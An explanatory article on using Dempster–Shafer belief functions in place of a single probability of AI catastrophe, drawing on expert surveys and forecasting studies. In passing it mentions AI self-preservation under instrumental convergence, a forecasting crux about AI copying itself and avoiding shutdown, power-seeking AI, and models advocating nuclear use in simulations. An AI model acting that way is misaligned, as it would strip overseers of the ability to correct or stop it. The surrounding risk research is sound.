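# Belief functions and ranking theory as alternatives to a single probability of AI catastrophe

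## What is a belief function?

A belief function measures how strongly a body of evidence supports each possible answer to a question. It resembles a probability, but it can assign support to a group of answers without specifying how that support divides among them. The theory is usually called Dempster–Shafer theory, after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, and has been used in engineering, financial auditing and intelligence analysis. Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposed using it to assess whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, a question on which evidence is thin.

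People usually answer that question with a credence, meaning a degree of belief given as one probability between 0 and 1. A credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe has the popular name P(doom), though definitions of the outcome and the period vary. Write C for catastrophe and N for no catastrophe. Credences follow the rules of probability, so the credence in C and the credence in N must sum to one. Someone who puts 0.2 on catastrophe therefore puts 0.8 on its absence, even if they know of nothing that speaks against it. Belief functions relax that rule. (Ranking theory, another alternative to probability, gives up fractions and grades disbelief in whole steps.)

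### Frame, mass, Belief and Plausibility

A belief function starts with a list of possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. This list is called the frame, written Ω. For a die, the frame might have six members. For AI risk, the simplest frame has two, C (catastrophe) and N (no catastrophe).

Next comes mass. Imagine one unit of support, cut into pieces, with each piece laid on some set of answers. Ordinary probability requires every piece to end up on a single answer. Here a piece may rest on a set of several answers, which means that the evidence points to that set and no further. Formally, a mass function m gives every subset of the frame a number between 0 and 1, such that

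$$m(\emptyset) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{A \subseteq \Omega} m(A) = 1.$$

The empty set gets nothing because one of the answers must be true. Two totals then follow for any claim A, where a claim is just a set of answers:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B) = 1 - \mathrm{Bel}(\text{not } A).$$

Belief (capitalized for the technical sense) in a claim A is the total mass on all sets that imply A, and it measures the evidence for A. The plausibility of A is the total mass on all sets compatible with A, and it measures how far the evidence leaves A open.

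*Theory of belief functions*, by Thierry Denœux, illustrates these sums with a murder case with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness who is drunk 20% of the time saw the murderer leave in the dark and can say only that it was a man. So 0.8 of the mass goes to the set {Peter, John} and 0.2 goes to the whole frame. None goes to Mary alone, because the witness being drunk is not evidence that she did it. The claim that a man did it has Belief 0.8 and Plausibility 1. Mary's guilt has Belief 0 and Plausibility 0.2. Peter's guilt and John's guilt each have Belief 0 and Plausibility 1.

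Peter and John each have a Belief of zero, yet the claim that one of them did it has a Belief of 0.8. No probability function allows this, because the probability of "Peter or John" must be the sum of their separate probabilities. In Nicholas Smith's view, set out in *Respecting evidence* (2022), belief functions differ from probability functions mainly because they let evidence support a group directly. A probability function must divide the 0.8 between Peter and John, though the testimony gives no basis for doing so. Smith regards the failure to add up, which textbooks often present as the defining oddity of belief functions, as a consequence of this difference.

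A frame of n answers has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets that can hold mass, so a six-sided die has 63. In practice most of them get none, and the murder case needed only two.

### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn introduces the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you want to know whether the next roll will show a star.

The frame has two members, "star" and "no star". Each face carries one sixth of the mass. The face with the star contributes 1/6 to "star", the two blank faces contribute 2/6 to "no star", and the three hidden faces contribute 3/6 to the pair, since each could have a star or be blank.

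| Set | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6 |
| No star | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 + 3/6 = 5/6 |
| Either | 3/6 | 1 | 1 |

The mass left on the whole frame is the ignorance, here 3/6. With two outcomes it is always the gap between Belief and Plausibility.

Lohn puts the probability of a star at 1/3 because one in three of the visible faces has a star, which assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who instead gave each hidden face an even chance of a star would get 1/6 plus half of 3/6, or 5/12. Both assumptions are reasonable, and nothing anyone has seen of the die favors one over the other, but the figures 1/6 and 4/6 don't depend on either.

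### Writing a judgment about AI as a triplet

A frame of two outcomes has only three sets that can hold mass, so three numbers describe the whole belief function. Lohn writes them as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the mass on catastrophe, N is the mass on no catastrophe, I is the ignorance, and the three sum to one. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. For the die, with a star in place of catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Dempster came to use much the same notation in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians* (2007), which attaches three numbers to each assertion: how much probability supports it, how much opposes it and how much is left over for "don't know".

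Lohn points out that when an expert says "20%" about an AI catastrophe, an analyst could write this down as [0.2, 0, 0.8] or as [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Belief in catastrophe is 0.2 either way. The first triplet means the expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so the Plausibility of catastrophe is 1. The second means the expert has enough evidence to settle the odds at four to one against, so the Plausibility is only 0.2. The analyst can't tell from "20%" alone whether the expert meant one of these or something in between.

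Belief functions have two limiting cases. If all the mass sits on single outcomes, ignorance is zero and Belief equals Plausibility for every claim. The belief function is then a probability function, so ordinary credences are a special case of the theory. If all the mass sits on the whole frame, ignorance is total and the triplet is [0, 0, 1]. Catastrophe and no catastrophe then each have Belief 0 and Plausibility 1.

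Smith uses a coin to show why one might want both. Max knows nothing about whether the coin is fair. If Max must give a probability for heads, 0.5 is a natural choice. A laboratory then examines the coin and reports that its chance of heads is exactly 0.5. Max's probability stays the same, although Max has gone from no evidence to excellent evidence. The masses do change, from [0, 0, 1] to [0.5, 0.5, 0], with heads in the first place and tails in the second. A defender of probability can correctly answer that the difference shows up elsewhere, for example in how fast Max's credence would shift after a run of heads, but someone who hears only the single number cannot recover it.

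### Where a mass comes from

Masses seem easy to assign for a die because its faces can be counted. Real-world evidence seldom comes as cases that can be counted, and the theory's standard example of it is a witness who may be unreliable. In *Probability judgement*, a lecture given in Munich, Shafer (2016) makes the witness a friend called Betty, whom Shafer judges reliable with probability 0.9. Betty says that a limb has fallen on Shafer's car.

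There are two questions in play, and probabilities are available for only one of them, whether Betty is reliable. Her statement links it to the other question, whether a limb fell. If she is reliable, a limb fell. If she is unreliable, her words carry no information, and a limb may or may not have fallen. So the 0.9 passes to the set {fell} and the 0.1 passes to the set {fell, did not fall}. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, a reply to critics from 1992, gives the general form. Let ω stand for a possible state of the witness, and Γ(ω) for the set of answers that remain possible in that state. Then

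$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = P\{\omega : \Gamma(\omega) \subseteq A\}.$$

Belief in a claim is the probability of the states of the evidence that would guarantee the claim. Belief that a limb fell on the car is therefore 0.9, and belief that no limb fell on it is 0. This zero means only that Betty's testimony gives no reason to think the car wasn't hit, whereas a probability of zero would mean certainty that it was.

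A Bayesian, who would assign a probability to the answer itself and revise it as evidence arrives, can handle the same testimony but needs more input. Shafer (2013), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper first given at a meeting in 1985, works through the comparison with another acquaintance, Fred, who speaks truthfully 80% of the time and carelessly otherwise. Fred announces that the streets are slippery. The belief function is immediate: Belief 0.8 that they are slippery, Belief 0 that they are not. The Bayesian must also supply p, the probability of slippery streets before Fred spoke, and q, the chance that a careless remark by Fred happens to be right. The answer is then

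$$P(\text{slippery} \mid \text{announcement}) = \frac{0.8p + 0.2pq}{0.8p + 0.2pq + 0.2(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

With p and q both at 0.5, this comes to 0.9. With p at 0.1, it drops to 0.5, because the initial improbability of the announcement also lowers the probability that Fred was being truthful, from 0.8 to 0.44. Shafer considers the Bayesian argument better when there is decent evidence for p and q, since it uses more of what is known. If p and q are little more than guesses, Shafer finds the belief function's 0.8 more convincing.

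An expert on AI risk would be a witness like Betty and Fred, but the expert's reliability would be harder to estimate. Betty's 0.9 is based on experience with similar witnesses whose statements someone could later check. Nobody has a record of correct and incorrect forecasts of AI catastrophe, so a figure for an expert's reliability would itself be a judgment call.

### From lower probabilities to degrees of belief

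Reasoning of this kind dates back to at least 1699, when George Hooper, an English clergyman, published rules for the credibility of testimony. If two independent witnesses, reliable with probabilities p₁ and p₂, report the same event, Hooper's rule and the modern theory both give the event a credibility of 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), the chance that at least one of them is reliable.

The idea began in statistics. In *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, Dempster (1967) started with a known probability measure on one space and a mapping from each of its points to several points in another. (Betty's two states and the answers they allow are a small example.) Together, the measure and the mapping determine lower and upper bounds on the probability of each event in the second space, though not always an exact probability. Dempster called these bounds lower and upper probabilities.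 The aim was to use data to draw conclusions about the unknown quantities in a statistical model without first assigning them probabilities.

Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls taking Dempster's course at Harvard in 1971 and then wondering why the calculus should not also be used for non-statistical evidence. In his 1973 doctoral dissertation, Shafer renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief". He published the book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* in 1976, and in 1981 Jeff Barnett, a researcher at Northrop, named the theory after both men. The joint name obscured some differences. Philippe Smets, who developed a version of the theory in Brussels, doubted that either founder would recognise his own model in what people called a Dempster–Shafer model.

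### Bounds on a probability, or strength of evidence?

The name "lower probability", which Shafer replaced, suggests that a true but unknown probability lies between the Belief and the Plausibility. This reading is always mathematically possible. Every way of dividing each mass among the members of its set produces a probability function. The lowest value these functions give a claim is its Belief, and the highest is its Plausibility. For the die, the reading is also literally correct, because the hidden faces bear between zero and three stars, so the chance of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6.

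In Betty's case, by contrast, the 0.9 is the frequency of reliable witnesses, not of limbs falling on cars. Some probability functions do give a fallen limb at least 0.9, but Shafer calls the family of all such functions "a purely mathematical construct, with no conceptual significance". On this reading, Belief measures the strength of the evidence and is not a bound on any probability. Dempster eventually agreed that the original terms had invited confusion, writing that "true probabilities nowhere appear in the theory". Critics have proposed other readings, such as Judea Pearl's (1990) account of Belief as a "probability of provability", the probability that the evidence proves the claim.

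A second source shows why it matters whether Belief is read as a bound on a probability or as strength of evidence. In Shafer's example, Fred says that the streets are slippery, while a thermometer that is 99% likely to be working shows a temperature at which ice could not have formed. Read as bounds, these reports require the probability of slippery streets to be at least 0.8 and at most 0.01. No number satisfies both, so the analysis can go no further. Read as evidence, they are two conflicting arguments of unequal strength, and they can be combined using Dempster's rule, the theory's standard method for independent sources. The rule gives a Belief of 0.04 that the streets are slippery and 0.95 that they are not, with 0.01 left as ignorance. The resulting range for slippery streets, 0.04 to 0.05, lies outside both original bounds.

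The two readings are easy to confuse. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility do not always bound a probability, especially when experts conflict. Yet in the brief's courtroom example, where an 80% reliable Mrs. Peacock accuses Colonel Mustard, Lohn says the probability that the Colonel is guilty is actually higher than 80%. That holds only if the accusation doesn't lower one's trust in Mrs. Peacock. It would if the prior probability of guilt were low enough, just as Fred's improbable announcement lowered the Bayesian figure to 0.5.

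If an expert's triplet for AI catastrophe is [0.2, 0, 0.8], that expert's evidence supports catastrophe to degree 0.2 and does not support its absence at all. This should not be reported as "the probability of catastrophe is at least 20%". If another expert has strong evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief could be well below 0.2, even if neither expert has made a mistake.

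## How far do experts disagree about AI catastrophe, and what does one probability leave out?

Published credences in an AI catastrophe range from almost 0 to almost 1. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives as the two extremes the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Surveys and forecasting panels give a better idea of the spread across the field than two well-known people can, but their results depend heavily on exactly what the organizers asked.

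### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The most recent figures are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In May and June 2026, FRI asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median answer was 2% in a slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% in a rapid scenario, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

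An expert asked for a single probability has to average over scenarios like these. If the answer is 8%, readers can't tell whether the expert expects rapid progress or thinks even slow progress is dangerous.

FRI gave the same survey to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. One question was how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%, so the two groups roughly agree about disasters of this size.

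Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher numbers for the near future. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts judged how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be in the next five years. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities the average was 21.5%, whereas FRI's median expert gave a catastrophe by 2030 only a 1% chance, even with rapid progress. The two results are compatible because FRI's threshold for a catastrophe was more than 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study counted harm as catastrophic if it meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage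 to something like democracy.

Field surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers to look for the reasons behind the disagreement. They rated how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one cluster saw AI as a tool that people can control, and those in the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The two groups still shared some views. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so some must have agreed with both.

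Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as self-preservation. Field takes the link between knowledge and concern as a sign that unfamiliarity lowers concern, but the reason could equally be that worried people read more about safety. The sample is also limited, since only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

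Outside the expert panels, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. These figures come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which has evidently been updated since.

### Earlier surveys and the forecasting tournament

The research group AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean answer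 to nearly the same question before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, gave ranges rather than exact figures, and answered more than two years later. Their question also included a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded". Any of these differences could have raised the mean, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Participants tried to persuade one another during the tournament, but neither group changed the other's views much.

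The forecasting record so far gives little reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no significant correlation with their views of the long-term risks.

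### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023 FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI recruited eleven "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, most of them recommended by people at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and in the effective altruism community.

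All 22 gave a probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. They then spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. Rosenberg and colleagues report these results:

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
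|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, at the start | 0.1% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Lohn cites this study as showing a 250-fold disagreement, 0.25 against 0.001. Those were the medians at the start of the study, and the medians at the end, 0.20 and 0.0012, differ by a factor of about 170. Lohn also calls the outcome "extinction" in places, which is narrower than what FRI asked about. FRI picked the participants because they disagreed, so neither factor measures the spread among AI experts generally.

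Ratios can mislead here. At the start, the skeptics' highest estimate was thirty million times their lowest, though the two were only three percentage points apart.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, a recent development they had not learned about from the skeptics. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

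The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Each group could also summarize the other's arguments well. This counts somewhat against the idea that skeptics would worry more if they knew the arguments, although superforecasters may differ in this from the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey.

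The two groups also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. They looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Judging by the participants' own conditional forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

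The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and counted other severe harms, such as the loss of half the population, the skeptics' median probability was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

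The disagreement reflected different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group began from the precedent of humans, whose arrival drove many less intelligent species extinct. A single probability, whether 0.12% or 20%, leaves out this reasoning. Lohn reports that members of the FRI team have since called for giving more weight to alternative frameworks, including belief functions.

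### Are these numbers fit for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as research. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch does not meet this standard.

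Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as a car insurer does, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they know from thousands of small impacts how frequency falls with size, and they can calculate the damage using physics. There is no such theory for technological progress and the politics around it. The third is personal judgment, but they point out that experts' estimates in the tournament varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

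Could a good track record justify a judgment that the forecaster cannot explain? Narayanan and Kapoor think not, and use two imaginary forecasters to show why. F always states the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every very rare risk. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, a standard measure of accuracy. (Scoring both on the same events would remove much of the luck. By a rough calculation, it would then take about a hundred thousand forecasts, still far more than anyone will make.)

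The example shows how someone could overstate rare risks for a whole career without anyone noticing. It is less relevant to an answer of 25%, because a forecaster who habitually said 25% when the truth was 0.1% would soon be visibly wrong on questions that can be checked. Doubts about the concerned group's figures therefore have to rest on the lack of similar cases, which makes skill on other questions a poor guide to skill on this one. That is just as much a reason to doubt the skeptics' 0.12%.

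Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The tournament's results give this only limited support. Its participants underestimated how fast AI would progress, but we can't infer from this whether they were wrong about catastrophe.

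One reason to state numbers anyway is that they make disagreements clearer. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument for catastrophe into six steps, gave each a rough credence conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. He later raised this estimate to more than 10%. A reader who finds the total absurd can say which of the six credences is wrong and by how much. The phrase "a serious risk" is much harder to argue with, because two people can both accept it while one means 1% and the other 50%.

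Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gives another reason in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Recorded forecasts let later researchers see how beliefs about a risk have changed over time.

These are good reasons for experts to write numbers down, but they don't make the numbers accurate, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. For some decisions, accuracy may matter less than it seems. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of AI causing a catastrophe had reached or passed the most they would accept for the sake of leading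 the world in AI.

### Thin evidence, different questions and shared sources

Even a carefully considered credence doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In the adversarial collaboration, one member of the concerned group called their own forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and a skeptic considered long-term forecasts of this kind very unreliable. But the two groups' medians look no different from probabilities based on decades of accident statistics.

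Some surveys capture part of this uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts by FRI's experts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer. Analysts can see an expert's own uncertainty when the expert gives a range, such as the dates by which they think an event is 25% and 75% likely. A single probability of catastrophe has no such range. A Bayesian would look for the missing information in how the expert's probability would change with new evidence, but surveys seldom include that question.

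A confidence interval around the experts' average doesn't show how much they know about AI. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. That interval would shrink if they asked more experts, even if nobody learned anything new about AI.

A single probability also leaves out how the expert interpreted the question. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, or different routes to the same harm. Rewording the question can also change the size of a disagreement. When FRI asked the two groups about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, instead of about existential catastrophe, the skeptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The ratio between the medians fell from more than 100 to 32. Lohn suspects that some experts who give a "probability"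 are reporting the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, and shows that the two groups could have identical Beliefs despite their different medians.

A single probability also leaves out whether experts reached their views independently. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible, but it means that an expert's opinion already includes the opinions of colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians may now anchor later forecasters. In a Delphi study, experts see each other's answers by design.

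Suppose two experts each put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, then raise it to 20% after studying the evidence. Each expert's evidence has multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 4.75, from 1:19 to 1:4. If the two studied separate bodies of evidence, independent of each other whether or not a catastrophe is coming, someone who knew everything both had learned should apply that factor twice and arrive at about 54%. If they had read the same report, the answer would still be 20%. A survey would show two answers of 20% in either case.

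## What would it look like to report Belief and Plausibility instead of P(doom)?

An expert who now puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% might instead report a Belief of 0.1 (the evidence for it) and a Plausibility of 0.7 (how far the evidence is from ruling it out). Lohn recommends that policymakers collect figures like these by still asking experts for a probability but adding two questions, one about the case for a catastrophe and one about the case against.

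Policymakers can ask experts how certain they are that the catastrophe will occur and how certain they are that it won't, but Lohn prefers asking how strong the evidence is on each side. Either way, the two answers are C and N, and subtracting both from 1 gives the ignorance. Answers of 0.1 and 0.3 give the triplet [0.1, 0.3, 0.6], which produces the Belief and Plausibility in the example above.

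### Ignorance and randomness

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness, such as which face of a die will come up. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing what is on the faces. Lohn thinks that probability represents randomness very well but lack of knowledge poorly, and that most of the uncertainty about AI risk is lack of knowledge.

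Cyberattacks happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and even precise experimental results leave most of the question open. Lohn cites a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. The simulations had two rival powers, as in the Cold War around 1960. Nobody can infer from the 95% figure how a crisis would unfold among several powers today, or how far leaders would defer to an AI's advice.

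Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also attribute most of the uncertainty about AI to incomplete knowledge, but they still use probabilities. They propose mapping the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm and having experts estimate the likelihood of each step. For a Bayesian, a probability expresses a degree of belief whatever the source of the uncertainty, so incomplete knowledge is not in itself a reason to look for an alternative. Lohn also has to show that a single probability hides something a policymaker would want to know.

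### What 25% could mean

Lohn's main example starts from the median probability of 0.25 that the concerned group gave at the start of the adversarial collaboration. To connect it to a triplet, Lohn divides the mass on catastrophe by all the mass that is not ignorance:

$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}.$$

By this formula, 0.25 fits any triplet with three times as much mass on N as on C. An expert with enough evidence to settle the odds at three to one against catastrophe would report [0.25, 0.75, 0], while one with almost no evidence either way might report [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second. The difference could matter to a policymaker, since more research might change the second expert's mind but probably not the first's.

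Lohn suspects that some experts were really reporting a Belief. If so, their triplet would be [0.25, 0, 0.75], and the Plausibility of catastrophe would be 1.

Under the same formula, the two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. The skeptics' probability of 0.001 fits [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group's 0.25 fits [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both triplets give a Belief in catastrophe of 0.0005, even though the probabilities differ 250-fold. The groups would then disagree about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much remains unknown.

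Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, not as a finding that the groups agreed about the evidence for catastrophe. We cannot determine from the study's data whether they did, because the organizers asked for probabilities and many triplets fit each answer. The formula fixes the ratio of C to N at 1:999 for the skeptics and 1:3 for the concerned group. If both have the same C, the skeptics must have 333 times as much N, so the disagreement is as large as before but is entirely about the evidence against catastrophe.

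A shared Belief also could not exceed 0.001, because C never exceeds the probability in this formula. The concerned group would then have to think there is practically no evidence for catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons they gave, such as the many species humans drove extinct. Lohn infers from those reasons that the concerned group would have a high C and the skeptics a high N.

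### Three conversions from triplet to probability

Lohn's formula is one of several ways to turn a triplet into a probability. The pignistic probability splits each mass equally among the outcomes in its set. With two outcomes, each gets half of the ignorance, so the probability of catastrophe is C + I/2. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows an example in which the pignistic method turns a Belief of 0.74 into a probability of 0.83. Normalized Plausibility divides the Plausibility of catastrophe by the sum of the Plausibilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe, giving (C + I)/(1 + I).

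| Triplet [C, N, I] | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 | (C + I)/(1 + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.1, 0.3, 0.6] | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.499 | 0.4995 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 1 | 0.625 | 0.57 |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The three agree when there is no ignorance and differ more as ignorance grows, because each depends on a different assumption about what the missing evidence would show.

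Lohn's formula, C/(C + N), uses the mass assigned to catastrophe (C) and to no catastrophe (N). It assumes that the mass assigned to ignorance would divide between them in the same proportion as the evidence so far. The formula makes most sense as a way to undo discounting, which means moving part of a source's mass to ignorance because the source may be unreliable. Suppose an expert says 25% and an analyst considers the expert only 0.4% reliable. The analyst multiplies 0.25 and 0.75 by 0.004, moves the rest to ignorance, and gets [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Applying the formula then gives back the expert's original 0.25, but an analyst who trusts the expert so little has hardly any reason to adopt that figure.

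The formula works worst when evidence is scarce and all on one side. The triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] represents very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, yet the formula converts it to a probability of 1. It would do the same to Lohn's [0.25, 0, 0.75], though Lohn does not apply it there. For total ignorance, [0, 0, 1], it is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

The pignistic probability avoids these results by assuming that, where evidence is missing, every outcome on the list is equally likely.

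Normalized Plausibility is the probability a Bayesian would reach by starting from 0.5 and treating the triplet as independent evidence. This evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by (C + I)/(N + I). For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] that factor is 0.998, so a starting probability of 0.5 becomes 0.4995, and 10% becomes 9.98%. So little evidence should leave people roughly where they began. In a footnote, Lohn describes ignorance as "effectively a uniform prior", meaning a starting probability of 0.5, but that description fits normalized Plausibility, not the brief's own formula.

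The choice of conversion matters for Lohn's example. If experts reason as the pignistic formula assumes, someone who says 25% can have at most 0.5 ignorance, which gives the triplet [0, 0.5, 0.5]. With normalized Plausibility, the limit is one third. Under either conversion, 25% cannot represent the almost total ignorance of [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. For a skeptic who says 0.1%, the limits on ignorance are about 0.002 and 0.001, respectively. The two groups could still share a Belief of 0.0005, but the skeptics would then have to think they already knew nearly everything relevant.

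Policymakers who asked all three of Lohn's questions could find out which conversion, if any, matches how experts think. If an expert answered 0.1 for the evidence for catastrophe and 0.3 for the evidence against, a stated probability of 0.25 would match Lohn's formula, 0.4 would match the pignistic formula, and 0.44 would match normalized Plausibility. A stated probability of 0.02 would match none of them, and would have to rest on something missing from the triplet, such as a prior view that catastrophes are rare.

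### Splitting catastrophe into kinds

The pignistic probability has its own weakness, because it depends on how finely someone lists the outcomes. The adversarial collaboration's definition covered both extinction and collapse, so an analyst could list three outcomes: extinction, collapse and neither. Suppose the evidence is the same as before and doesn't favor extinction over collapse. Then 0.001 of the mass goes to the pair {extinction, collapse}, 0.003 goes to "neither", and 0.996 stays on the whole frame. Two of the three outcomes are now catastrophes, so catastrophe receives two thirds of the 0.996, and its pignistic probability rises from 0.499 to 0.665.

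With k kinds of catastrophe and a single "no catastrophe", the formula becomes

$$C + \frac{k}{k+1}\, I.$$

With the same evidence, the analyst gets 0.748 by dividing catastrophe into three kinds, 0.897 by dividing it into nine, and 0.25 by leaving catastrophe whole and dividing its absence into three kinds.

Belief and Plausibility stay at 0.001 and 0.997 however the analyst divides the list of outcomes, and C/(C + N) stays at 0.25. Normalized Plausibility is stable only if the analyst compares catastrophe as a whole with its absence. If the analyst instead calculates it for each outcome separately and adds the values for the catastrophes, the total is 0.67 with two kinds of catastrophe.

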